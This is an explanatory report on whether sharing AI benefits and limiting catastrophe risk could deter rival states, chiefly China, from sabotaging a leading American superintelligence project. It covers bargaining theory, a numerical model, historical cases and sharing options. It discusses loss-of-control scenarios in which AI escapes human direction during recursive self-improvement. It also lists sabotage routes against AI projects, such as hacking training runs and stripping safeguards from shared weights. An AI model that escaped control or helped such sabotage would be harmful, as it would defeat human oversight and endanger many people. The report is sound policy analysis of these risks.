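# Sharing benefits and limiting risk: could agreements between states make rivals less likely to disrupt a superintelligence project?

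## What is the proposal, and which fears is it meant to reduce?

Superintelligence is AI vastly more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying to, and a state whose developers came close would alarm the other major powers. Some of them could hack the project's computers, secretly sabotage the training of new models, or at worst bomb the data centres. One proposed remedy is an agreement in which the leading state shares some of the benefits, such as money or access to AI systems, and agrees to keep the chance of catastrophe much lower than it would accept in a race. This is meant to give rivals more to gain from the project and less to fear from an accident, so that they leave it alone.

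The *leading project* is the company or government effort closest to superintelligence, together with the state that hosts it. A *rival state* is a major power outside the project that can disrupt it.

### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper uses *intelligence recursion* to mean fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. Its example is an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the pace of a human and is then copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. If each generation of AI designed the next fast enough, and progress did not soon level off, the result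 could be an "intelligence explosion" that ends in superintelligence. Sceptics answer that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production, which would hold back the effect on the economy.

*Loss of control* is an outcome in which no human, including the developer, can direct or stop an AI system. It could happen gradually, as people hand over more and more decisions, or because somebody deliberately releases a dangerous system. For a state watching a leading project, the most important case is an accident in which a recursion advances too fast for its safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is the likely result of any full-speed recursion with present methods, partly because nobody can test the later stages without taking the same risk. Other researchers are less certain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and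 Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The paper adds that when the stakes are this high, even a fear that is probably unfounded justifies precautions.

A state has a *decisive strategic advantage* when it can get its way against all others and keep that position. The strategy paper's term for this is "strategic monopoly". A cyberweapon that wrecked an enemy's power grid would give its owner great leverage but not a monopoly, because the enemy could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A monopoly would require a way around the nuclear deterrent, such as sensors that reveal submarines or a missile defence that stops the return strike. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence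 would struggle to overcome. He may be right, but a rival government would have to decide how much to risk on that.

A *preventive attack* is sabotage or force used to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later, rather than to repel an attack already under way. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme for this reason, but they never did so.

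### Who leads in late 2026

The leading developers are American, and the rival state that matters most is China. On the research group Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average and never less than four. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring. An article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, estimates a gap of six to seven months between released models in late 2026, and perhaps two more because American companies hold back their strongest systems. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports a shorter gap, with the best Chinese model taking only 93 days to match an American one. Tom's Hardware's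 *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* expects the gap to widen to as much as nine months as Washington closes loopholes in its chip controls and American firms make their models harder to copy. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites a figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, but that figure is a difference in score on a single benchmark and does not translate into months.

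Most of these numbers are well under a year, but they describe two countries moving at roughly the same speed. Even a lead that short could frighten a rival if the leader sped up first. Suppose the leader enters a recursion seven months before its rival could, and the recursion runs at the tenfold pace that Hendrycks and colleagues use as an illustration. By the time the rival can begin its own, the leader has made almost six years of progress at the old rate. The two sides' resources are also less equal than their models. According to ChinaTalk, the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not learn from American work, for example by training on the outputs of American models.

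China can be a rival in this sense even if it is not racing to build superintelligence, because a state with no such project of its own can still fear someone else's. Rendall and colleagues see little sign in China's public conduct that it is racing, and they trace the story of such a race mainly to the United States.

### What a rival has to fear

The leading project threatens the rival whether the project goes well or badly. If the developers keep control of what they build, their government may be able to dictate terms to everyone else, and if they lose control, the harm spreads beyond their country. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues use both points to argue against this recommendation. They say China would not wait to take American orders after a success, or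 wait while the Americans risked a failure.

These two fears call for different remedies because the interests behind them differ. No government gains when another country's AI escapes control, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so leader and rival both want to prevent it and may disagree only about how large the danger is. Their interests conflict over domination, because any freedom of action the leader gains over its rival is freedom the rival loses. The leading state's good intentions do not change this, and its next government may not share them.

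American statements do little to settle the question. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that democracies should keep their AI lead over autocracies "as large as possible". He wants the lead to give American companies time to slow down and work on safety. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes the passage and describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None had a clear answer. An official in Beijing could read a lead with no set limit as a safety margin for everyone, or just as well as preparation for dominance.

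A milder fear is exclusion. A rival might keep its political independence and its nuclear deterrent but still end up poor and economically dependent. AI that can do most work turns capital into labour, so a country's economic weight would depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. Growth could be very fast. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down. A country excluded from that progress would have to buy medicines and software from the country making it, at the price and on the conditions the seller chose.

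Exclusion from a project's benefits is a weak reason by itself to attack a nuclear-armed state. But it removes one reason not to attack, because a government that expects no benefits from the project would lose none by wrecking it.

### What each part of the agreement can do

*Benefit-sharing* means giving others gains from AI without much changing the balance of power, and it is meant to reduce the fear of exclusion. A rival with a claim on the proceeds has something to lose if the project fails, and it can expect to grow richer without building a superintelligence of its own. But because the balance of power stays much the same, the rival still faces the danger that the leader will one day use its position, and a leader with a decisive strategic advantage could stop sharing the gains. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that when a government hands out wealth to its citizens, the benefit "can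 prove fleeting" if the government later withholds it, and that a more durable arrangement would hand out power as well. They don't apply this argument to relations between states, but it seems to hold there at least as strongly. Giving a rival capabilities or decision rights that do shift the balance is *power-sharing*, which is a larger concession than the one proposed.

The other half of the agreement concerns *risk tolerance*, the probability of catastrophe that a decision-maker will accept to proceed. *Superintelligence Strategy* attributes high risk tolerance mostly to rivalry. It cites the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and suggests that officials who regard falling behind as intolerable might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control. It favors keeping the risk near the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the first atomic test. The main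 way to lower the risk is to go slower. People would have to meaningfully inspect the work of the AIs doing the research while the recursion ran, which the paper concedes would slow it greatly.

A leader that kept to such a limit would directly ease the fear of loss of control. It would also partly ease the fear of domination, because a slow recursion gives the rival time to see what is happening and to adapt or catch up. But reducing the chance of losing control also raises the chance that the leader will control a superintelligence. Suppose a rival expects the leading project to run to completion and puts the chance of losing control at 20%. It must then put the chance of a superintelligence under the leader's control at 80%. If a safety agreement cuts the first number to 1%, the second rises to 99%. A government that cares most about its population's survival will welcome this change,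 but one that thinks subjection is almost as bad as catastrophe will gain very little and have nearly as much reason for sabotage as before.

Neither sharing benefits nor limiting risk removes the rival's fear of domination. Limiting risk can even increase that fear by making the project more likely to succeed. The rival would need some further reassurance, such as a share in decisions about the technology or a policy of *restraint*, under which the leader would not threaten other states' survival even if AI made it able to. However, the leader could abandon restraint once it had become strong enough.

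### Where the pairing comes from

The two promises appear together in the closing paragraph of *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, with "a low risk tolerance and negotiated benefit-sharing", that would eventually produce a superintelligence and raise human wellbeing. The supervision deserves as much attention as the two promises. If other states could watch the recursion and halt it, they would also have some protection against domination, which neither benefit-sharing nor a low risk tolerance gives them. How much protection they had would depend on who sat on the supervising body and whether it could enforce a decision against the host state.

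The paragraph leaves open which benefits the parties would negotiate over, who would be entitled to them, what level of risk would count as low, and who would measure it. It sketches how matters might end, and comes at the close of a paper mainly about how to restrain states in the meantime, chiefly through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

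The order of events in the sketch also matters. First the standoff keeps every state from racing ahead. AI short of superintelligence then spreads through the economy and makes countries richer, their leaders see more to gain from trade with one another, and détente follows. The supervised recursion comes after that, between governments that already fear each other less. To prevent sabotage, the same bargain would have to work much earlier, while the rival still distrusts the leading state and might be weighing an attack, and the paper offers no argument that it would.

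## When would a rival state choose to disrupt a leading project?

A government would attack a leading project if it expected to end up worse off by waiting. But an attack on a nuclear-armed country could be disastrous for both sides, so the two governments should be able to find an agreement they both prefer to fighting. Political scientists have long asked why states in this position sometimes fight anyway. Much of their answer is that a state about to become far stronger cannot easily bind itself to behave well afterwards.

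### Why states fight when both stand to lose

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, reasoned that there should therefore be a peaceful settlement that both states prefer to fighting. He then examined why rational governments might fail to reach it, and gave most weight to private information and commitment problems.

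Private information makes compromise harder because each side knows things about its own strength that the other cannot see, and may gain by hiding them or bluffing. Before the 1904 war with Japan, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, so they refused to compromise. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake, because a boast would have convinced nobody and explaining the war plan would have ruined it. AI projects are also hard to judge from outside. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that satellites can show how big a data centre is but not which algorithms it is running.

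A commitment problem can cause war even when neither side has any secrets. Suppose one state is growing stronger and promises not to exploit its new strength. Once it is stronger, it can demand more, and the other state will have to give way. Both governments can foresee this, so the promise is not a *credible commitment*, one that others believe will be kept. The declining state may then prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. In Fearon's account, it need not expect an invasion to make this choice, because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" later. The rising state need not be greedy or dishonest, since its new strength is enough to tempt it.

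Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be for a declining state to prefer war. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 a year, each has an even chance of winning a war today, and a war would permanently destroy 20% of the value. If the declining state fights now, it can expect half of the remaining 0.8, or 0.4 a year. If it waits until its opponent's chance of winning has risen to 90%, the opponent could expect 0.72 from a war and will accept no less in peace. That leaves the declining state with 0.28, so it does better to fight now. If the opponent's chance would rise only to 60%, the declining state could keep 0.52, so it would wait.

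More generally, let k be the fraction that war destroys and Δ the rise in the opponent's chance of winning. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state fights when

Δ(1 − k) > k.

With k at 0.2, the tipping point is a rise of 25 percentage points. The rising state can't solve the problem by compensating the declining state in advance, because it can hand over at most the present year's full value before the shift, and the declining state would lose something every year afterward.

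The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. In Powell's general result, bargaining fails when the shift within a single period is larger than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting. If the same shift took many years, the rising state might always be able to offer its rival enough to make peace better than fighting. An intelligence recursion could compress the shift into a few months. A leader that slowed down to reduce risk would weaken its rival's motive for a preventive attack, even if nobody was worried about accidents, provided the rival believed it would stay slow.

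Fearon also describes a remedy. If states can reliably transfer the sources of military power, the rising state may gain by giving some away, because this makes it less likely to be attacked. European diplomats once called this "compensation", under which a country that won territory was supposed to let the other powers gain some too. For superintelligence, the nearest equivalent would be sharing power rather than money, such as by giving the rival advanced chips or a veto over how the leader uses its models.

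Better information does not always make conflict less likely either. Powell points out that British leaders became more willing to fight Hitler as they learned more about what he wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, they were increasingly confident that satisfying him would be worse than fighting him. Similarly, a rival that learned more about a leading project might find that it had been worrying too little.

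### A model of the rival's choice

The following model, which is this report's own illustration, treats the rival's decision as a single choice between waiting and attacking. The numbers are invented to show how sharing benefits and limiting risk work together.

- r is the chance that the project ends in loss of control, which would cost the rival L.
- d is the chance that a leader who keeps control goes on to dominate the rival, which would cost the rival V.
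- s is what the rival gains from its share of the benefits if the leader does not dominate it.
- c is the cost of attacking, including the expected retaliation.
- a is the chance that an attack works.

If the rival waits, it loses L with probability r. Otherwise the project stays under control, and the rival either loses V or collects s. The value of waiting is therefore

W = (1 − r)[(1 − d)s − dV] − rL.

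If the rival attacks, it pays c whatever happens. A successful attack stops the project and leaves the rival at zero apart from that cost. A failed one leaves it where waiting would have left it, with W. So attacking is worth (1 − a)W − c, and the rival waits when

W ≥ (1 − a)W − c.

Subtracting (1 − a)W from both sides and dividing by a gives

W ≥ −c/a.

The right-hand side is the average cost per successful attack. If an attack costs 20 and always works, the rival tolerates any prospect no worse than −20. If it works only half the time, the rival tolerates any prospect no worse than −40.

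Let V and L both be 100, so that the rival thinks subjection is as bad as a catastrophe. Let c be 20, which is like a one-in-five chance of a war as bad as either. Let d be 0.2. A government might arrive at that figure if it saw a 50% chance that superintelligence would make domination possible and a 40% chance that the leader would then go through with it. With a 10% risk of losing control and no sharing, W is 0.9 × (−20) − 10, or −28. That is worse than the −20 from attacking, so a rival whose attack is sure to work will attack.

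| Chance of domination (d) | Risk of losing control (r) | Rival's share (s) | Value of waiting (W) | If an attack always works | If it works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 | −28.0 | attacks | waits |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 10 | −20.8 | attacks | waits |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0 | −20.8 | attacks | waits |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 10 | −12.9 | waits | waits |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0 | −46.0 | attacks | attacks |
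| 0.4 | 0.10 | 10 | −40.6 | attacks | attacks |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 0 | −40.6 | attacks | attacks |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 10 | −34.7 | attacks | waits |

When the chance of domination is 20% and an attack always works, neither sharing benefits nor limiting risk is enough by itself to keep the rival from attacking, but the two together are. Each also makes the other slightly more effective, because the rival collects its share only if the project stays under control, so a safer project makes the share worth more. The two measures happen to have the same effect on their own with these numbers.

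The result depends heavily on d, the chance the rival assigns to domination. Without an agreement, the rival waits only if d is below about 0.11. With both measures, it waits if d is below about 0.27, but a rival that puts d at 0.4 still attacks. With the accident risk already at 1%, the leader would have to raise the share from 10 to about 35 to persuade that rival to wait. Cutting the risk also helps less when domination is likely. For a rival with no share, the cut from 10% to 1% is worth 7.2 at d = 0.2 but only 5.4 at d = 0.4, because avoiding an accident is then more likely to lead to domination.

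A rival whose attack might fail may choose to wait even without an agreement. If an attack works only half the time and d is 0.2, the rival waits in all four cases. If d is 0.4, it waits only if the leader both shares benefits and limits risk. So the agreement matters most when a rival has a fairly good way to attack and fears domination but isn't certain of it.

So far we have assumed that the rival believes the leader's promises. Suppose instead that it thinks the leader is equally likely to keep both promises or break both. At d = 0.2, waiting is then worth the average of −12.9 and −28, or about −20.4, and a rival whose attack is sure to work would attack. It would wait only if it thought the leader had at least a 53% chance of keeping its promises. This is the commitment problem again, and a later section discusses how the leader could make its promises believable.

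### What the model leaves out

The model overstates the value of attacking relative to waiting in two ways. First, it assumes that a successful attack ends the danger for good. Real sabotage might only delay the project, and the leader could rebuild in a hardened site with better security. Second, it understates the harm a failed attack would do to the rival. A leader that survived an attack would probably stop sharing and become more hostile, leaving the rival worse off than if it had waited.

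Other omissions have the opposite effect. The model leaves out the cost of waiting, although a rival that waits may have to spend heavily on its own AI and defences for years. Powell describes this as a separate cause of war, in which a state may fight because guarding against a threat forever costs more than trying to remove it once. A government might also fear that subjection would be worse than death, which would make V larger than L.

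Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists ways China could attack, from hacking training runs and secretly paying criminals to cut cables to assassinations, missile strikes, and nuclear explosions high above the United States that would wreck its electronics. In the model, whether an attack is worthwhile depends only on the ratio of c to a. A hack that costs 2 and works one time in ten is therefore worthwhile in the same cases as a strike that costs 20 and always works. A rival that would never bomb a data centre might still hack one, and it could try again if the hack failed.

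The quantities also affect one another. A slower project gives the rival time to catch up, which reduces d as well as r. Shared technology could help the rival build its own superintelligence, which might frighten the leader. Both r and d are also only the rival's guesses. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that a rival may doubt whether AI can give any state a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use it against others. Each doubt lowers d, so a modest increase in trust might be enough to prevent an attack. But the rival may also overestimate the danger. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers treated the Go-playing program AlphaGo, built by a Google-owned company, as a sign of American state power. A government that thinks this way may blame the US government for plans that are only a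 company's.

Finally, the leader in the model only waits to see whether it will be attacked. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the United States and China can sabotage each other. In the simplest version of the game, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, yet they end up sabotaging each other. The incentives get worse when Root adds destabilising new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike. Cooperation starts to look possible only when he includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

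### What governments have done in the past

Preventive motives are common in the history of great-power war. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who argued that every war between the European great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would soon let it push harder in the Balkans and break up Austria-Hungary, their ally. Russia might have liked to promise not to do this, but it could not have bound itself to keep that promise once it was stronger. Even so, Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself. The Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and the fear made them more willing to risk that it would not.

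The American debate over China's nuclear programme is a closer parallel, because the danger came from a new technology. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). President Kennedy was worried enough about a Chinese bomb that in July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about stopping it, possibly by force, but Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials studied air strikes and covert sabotage, but a State Department analysis argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not much change the balance of power. In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month.

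This case fits Powell's theory fairly well. The Americans expected a shift in power that they could accept, and an attack might have failed or led to a wider war. The case is less reassuring about superintelligence, because a rival that expected another state to gain a decisive strategic advantage would face a far larger shift than the State Department expected.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied a wider set of cases, in which a government attacked another country's nuclear programme or seriously considered it between 1941 and 2000. Governments were more likely to do so when the two countries had already fought each other, when their foreign policies diverged, and when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. The first two conditions fit China and the United States, which fought in Korea and disagree about a great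 deal, but the third does not, because the leading AI projects are in a democracy. The study also covers only threats to countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, whereas a state that attacked American data centres would be attacking a country with thousands of warheads, and with more computing power and stronger AI than its own.

Rendall and colleagues think the Cuban missile crisis shows that an opponent's nuclear weapons are not always enough to deter a state. In 1962 the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. However, it imposed a naval blockade and then negotiated a settlement, and never bombed the missile sites. The case is better evidence that governments will run grave risks in a crisis than that they will strike first.

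### How likely is an attack over AI?

Estimates of how likely rivals are to disrupt a leading project vary widely, because there are no past cases to count and researchers must rely on judgement. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues, who expect states to sabotage any bid for dominance, at the high end, and Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at the research organisation RAND at the low end. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out a framework of the conditions that push states towards preventive war and applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can at least match humans. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

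There are good reasons to expect a rival to hold back. Rendall and colleagues note that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it, and that cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a project. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think war would be much more likely if the other side's AI systems were plainly going through an intelligence explosion. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

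Much of the disagreement is about how fast the balance of power would change. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to be uneven across fields, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. If so, there would be no single moment when one country could gain complete dominance or when the other would have a clear reason to strike. He also doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. By his account, Chinese experts do not currently see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. He concedes that this could change if leaders came to expect a sudden leap, whether or not they were right.

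Fearon's theory explains why a large shift in power can lead to war, but he himself questions whether AI could produce a shift that large against a nuclear-armed state. He raises this doubt in a chapter for the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Rendall and colleagues report that he also asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is assumed to be beyond human conception. They answer that a threat is not improbable just because it is hard to conceive of.

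Delaney gives the most explicit figures. He puts the chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment from an American superintelligence at about 70%. If it does, he sees a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI development by at least six months. He multiplies these to get 42%, treating them as largely independent, and both are personal guesses. The RAND study finds a low probability of war, but much of the gap may be because Delaney's figure also includes hacking and deniable sabotage. The LessWrong essay is more pessimistic than RAND about war itself. It puts the chance that a country building superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage above 50%, and describes a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

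Even a low probability of preventive war would matter, given the harm such a war could do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war as one of five separate ways a race could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. They think such a war is particularly plausible if the state that might win the race won't, or can't, commit to not dominating the others.

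Given this evidence, a rival is much more likely to choose secret sabotage than open war. Delaney notes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, while missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behaviour. A hack also costs less and makes it easier to back down. But it is still risky, because the leading state might mistake it for the start of a larger attack or retaliate more strongly than the rival expected.

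The danger could also grow quickly, because it depends on what leaders believe. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, argued from the RAND study that advisers who convince politicians that AI will transform the world may help them prepare, but may also give them a reason to attack. An agreement based on a shared understanding of the risks would face the same difficulty, because a rival that did not already take superintelligence seriously would have to start doing so before it saw any point in signing.

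The RAND study also argues that a preventive attack is more likely to be aimed at preserving a monopoly on AGI than at preventing one. The state that gets there first may therefore be the one that attacks, to stop others from catching up. It would be the stronger side by then, and it would know from experience what the technology could do. An agreement that only persuaded the rival to wait would not remove this danger. The leader would also have to promise to leave other countries' projects alone after its own had succeeded, and the rival would have to decide whether to believe that promise.

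## What could a leading state share, and which fears would it ease?

A leading state could offer its rival money, AI systems, the means to build them, protection, or a say in how the project proceeds. Money mainly addresses the fear of exclusion. A say in the project can also ease the fears of domination and of an accident, but it requires the leader to give up some of its freedom to act.

### Where benefits end and power begins

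Benefit-sharing is hard to distinguish from power-sharing, because a government can use almost anything valuable to gain power. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the receiver would still have if the giver turned hostile the next day.

A modest payment to another state is a benefit, but a large one that the giver cannot reclaim is a form of power-sharing, whatever the treaty calls it. The receiver can spend the money on anything, including missiles. If a state spends 2% of its income on defence, a transfer worth another 2% of that income could double its military budget.

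If a shared model runs on the giver's computers and the receiver only sends it requests, the receiver has nothing left once the giver cuts the connection. By then it may have rebuilt its hospitals and factories around the service. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, warn that a leading state that withdrew promised benefits could leave the receiving country more vulnerable than before. This kind of access shifts power towards the giver, so a rival might turn down even a generous offer.

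Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the system without the developer's permission and train away its safeguards. Handing over the weights is power-sharing, and the giver can't undo it. Older weights give the recipient less power, because in a fast intelligence recursion a copy a few months old might be several generations behind.

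Giving rivals a veto over deployment transfers no money or technology, but it is a large concession if the leader obeys it. If all the data centres are in the leader's territory, the leader may ignore a rival's objection in a crisis. "Deployment" also usually means releasing a model to outside users, whereas during recursive self-improvement the most important use of a model would be inside the project, helping to design its successor. A project could get a long way towards superintelligence without deploying anything, so a useful veto would have to cover training and internal use too.

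### What the leader could offer

In a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, Dennis and colleagues describe three routes for sharing benefits: financial proceeds, access to AI systems, and the resources needed to develop them. They mostly have developing countries in mind, but add that a dominant United States might offer competing states restricted, conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. They expect this to be politically harder than helping developing countries.

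A government could share financial proceeds by taxing AI companies and raising its foreign aid, or by paying into a global fund. It could also have a public body buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. Money is flexible, and the receiver can easily tell when it arrives. But rich countries have a poor record of sending it. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

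Sharing access could mean subsidies, lower prices in poorer countries, or models that anyone can download. Giving China access would reverse current practice. Dennis and colleagues note that in January 2025 China was not on the lists of supported countries for ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. The leading state could limit what it shared by offering an older model, or one built for a narrow purpose such as medicine.

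Development resources include chips, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. Each is of little use without the others, which is a serious obstacle for a poor country. China already has the engineers and the data, so extra chips would be much more useful to it than to most recipients. They would also help it catch up, which is why the United States restricts their export. Renting out computing power over the internet is more cautious, because the owner can reduce or end access at any time.

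*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI governance institute, combines redistribution and technology transfer with efforts to stop the spread of dangerous capabilities. These aims conflict sharply when the recipient is a rival state, because the capabilities it would most want for its own protection are often the dangerous ones.

The leader could also offer other states security and a role in overseeing the project. Security might mean better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, or a promise not to use AI in certain ways. As a modest precedent, the United States shares space tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions. The oversight role could range from helping to test new models to holding a veto over the next training run.

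| What the leader shares | Fear it mainly eases | Can the leader take it back? | Can the rival tell it has arrived? | Does it strengthen the rival militarily? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Exclusion | Only payments not yet made | Yes | If the sums are large |
| Shares in the project | Exclusion | Yes, by freezing or seizing them | Yes, though a company can hide profits | If the dividends are large |
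| Access to AI systems | Exclusion | Yes, at once | Mostly, though it may be getting a weaker version | Somewhat, depending on the limits |
| Rented computing power | Exclusion | Yes, at once | Yes | Somewhat |
| Chips | Exclusion and domination | Not easily after delivery | Yes | Yes |
| Model weights | Exclusion and domination | No | Yes, though they may contain hidden flaws | Yes, if they are recent |
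| Defensive technology | Domination | Only if it depends on the leader's support | Yes, if the rival can test it | Yes, and it may weaken the leader's deterrent |
| A promise not to attack or coerce | Domination | Yes | No, only that the leader has not broken it yet | No |
| Observers inside the project | Loss of control | Yes, by expelling them | Yes, though they may not see everything | Only if they learn secrets |
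| A veto | Domination and loss of control | Yes, unless the rival can enforce it | Only when the rival uses it | No, but it restrains the leader |

A cautious leading state would first offer things like access it can cut off, which would do little to ease a rival's fear of being dominated. Sharing chips and model weights would do more, because the rival would then have something of its own, but these are also what the leader would least want a rival to have. Promises and vetoes don't require handing over chips or weights, but they depend on the leader's continued cooperation unless something binds it.

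### Why sharing might cost the leader little

Superintelligence might create so much wealth that its owner would hardly miss a small part of it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) reason in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that for most people and organisations, each extra unit of wealth matters less than the one before. Since nobody knows who will build superintelligence first, they think it would generally be better to agree in advance to redistribute some of the gains, much as people buy insurance.

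The paper also describes a state so rich that 0.1% of its income could give everyone in the world an excellent life. It might not matter much whether that state gave 0.1% or 10%, as long as it gave something. The paper calls this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. In a more demanding example, everyone on Earth receives $40,000 a year out of 5% of world output. This would take an economy 50 to 75 times the size of the 2017 economy, or about six doublings. Over the past century, output per person doubled roughly every 35 years, but the paper cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that after human-level machine intelligence the economy could double every year or even every month.

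Fairness is another reason for a leading state to share. A village girl in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would bear part of the risk from superintelligence, so she should get part of the benefit if it goes well. A rival state could make the same claim on behalf of its whole population.

A common way to express the falling value of extra wealth is to measure the value of wealth by its logarithm, so that every doubling is worth the same. Suppose the leading state has an income of 30 and its rival has 20. Superintelligence multiplies the leader's income by 50, to 1,500, while the rival's stays at 20. The leader then gives the rival a tenth of its income, or 150.

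Cost to the leader: ln 1,500 − ln 1,350 = 0.105

Gain to the rival: ln 170 − ln 20 = 2.14

The gift adds about twenty times as much to the rival's welfare as it takes from the leader's. The leader may even gain overall if sharing prevents sabotage. Suppose the leader sees a 70% chance of finishing the project undisturbed, and would stay at its old income of 30 if the project were sabotaged. On a logarithmic scale, finishing improves on that outcome by ln 50, or 3.91, if the leader keeps everything, and by 3.81 if it gives a tenth away. Sharing is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing from 70% to 72%. A leader that valued every dollar equally would need a rise to 78%.

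The best-known plan for sharing such gains is the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise now to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them. Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Windfall Clause* entry, and *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) developed it in detail. The rates work like income tax brackets. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In the paper's example, a company that makes $5 trillion in profits in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profits.

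O'Keefe and colleagues also think the promise would be cheap, but their reason is that the company will probably never have to pay, not that extra wealth matters less and less. They assume that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of ever earning such profits, and calculate that the promise would have an expected cost of about $650 million in present value. That is some 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The expected cost is closer to $1 billion if the same payments are discounted from 2060 to 2019 at their rate of 10% a year.

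This argument weakens as a project approaches success. If the chance of a windfall rises from 1% to 50%, the expected cost of a promise to share it rises fiftyfold, and by more if the payments would also come sooner. Companies and governments should find it easiest to promise early, while nobody knows who will win. But early promises may not last. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and intended to give anything above the cap to a nonprofit, but Dennis and colleagues cite reports that it was planning to abandon this arrangement to attract investors.

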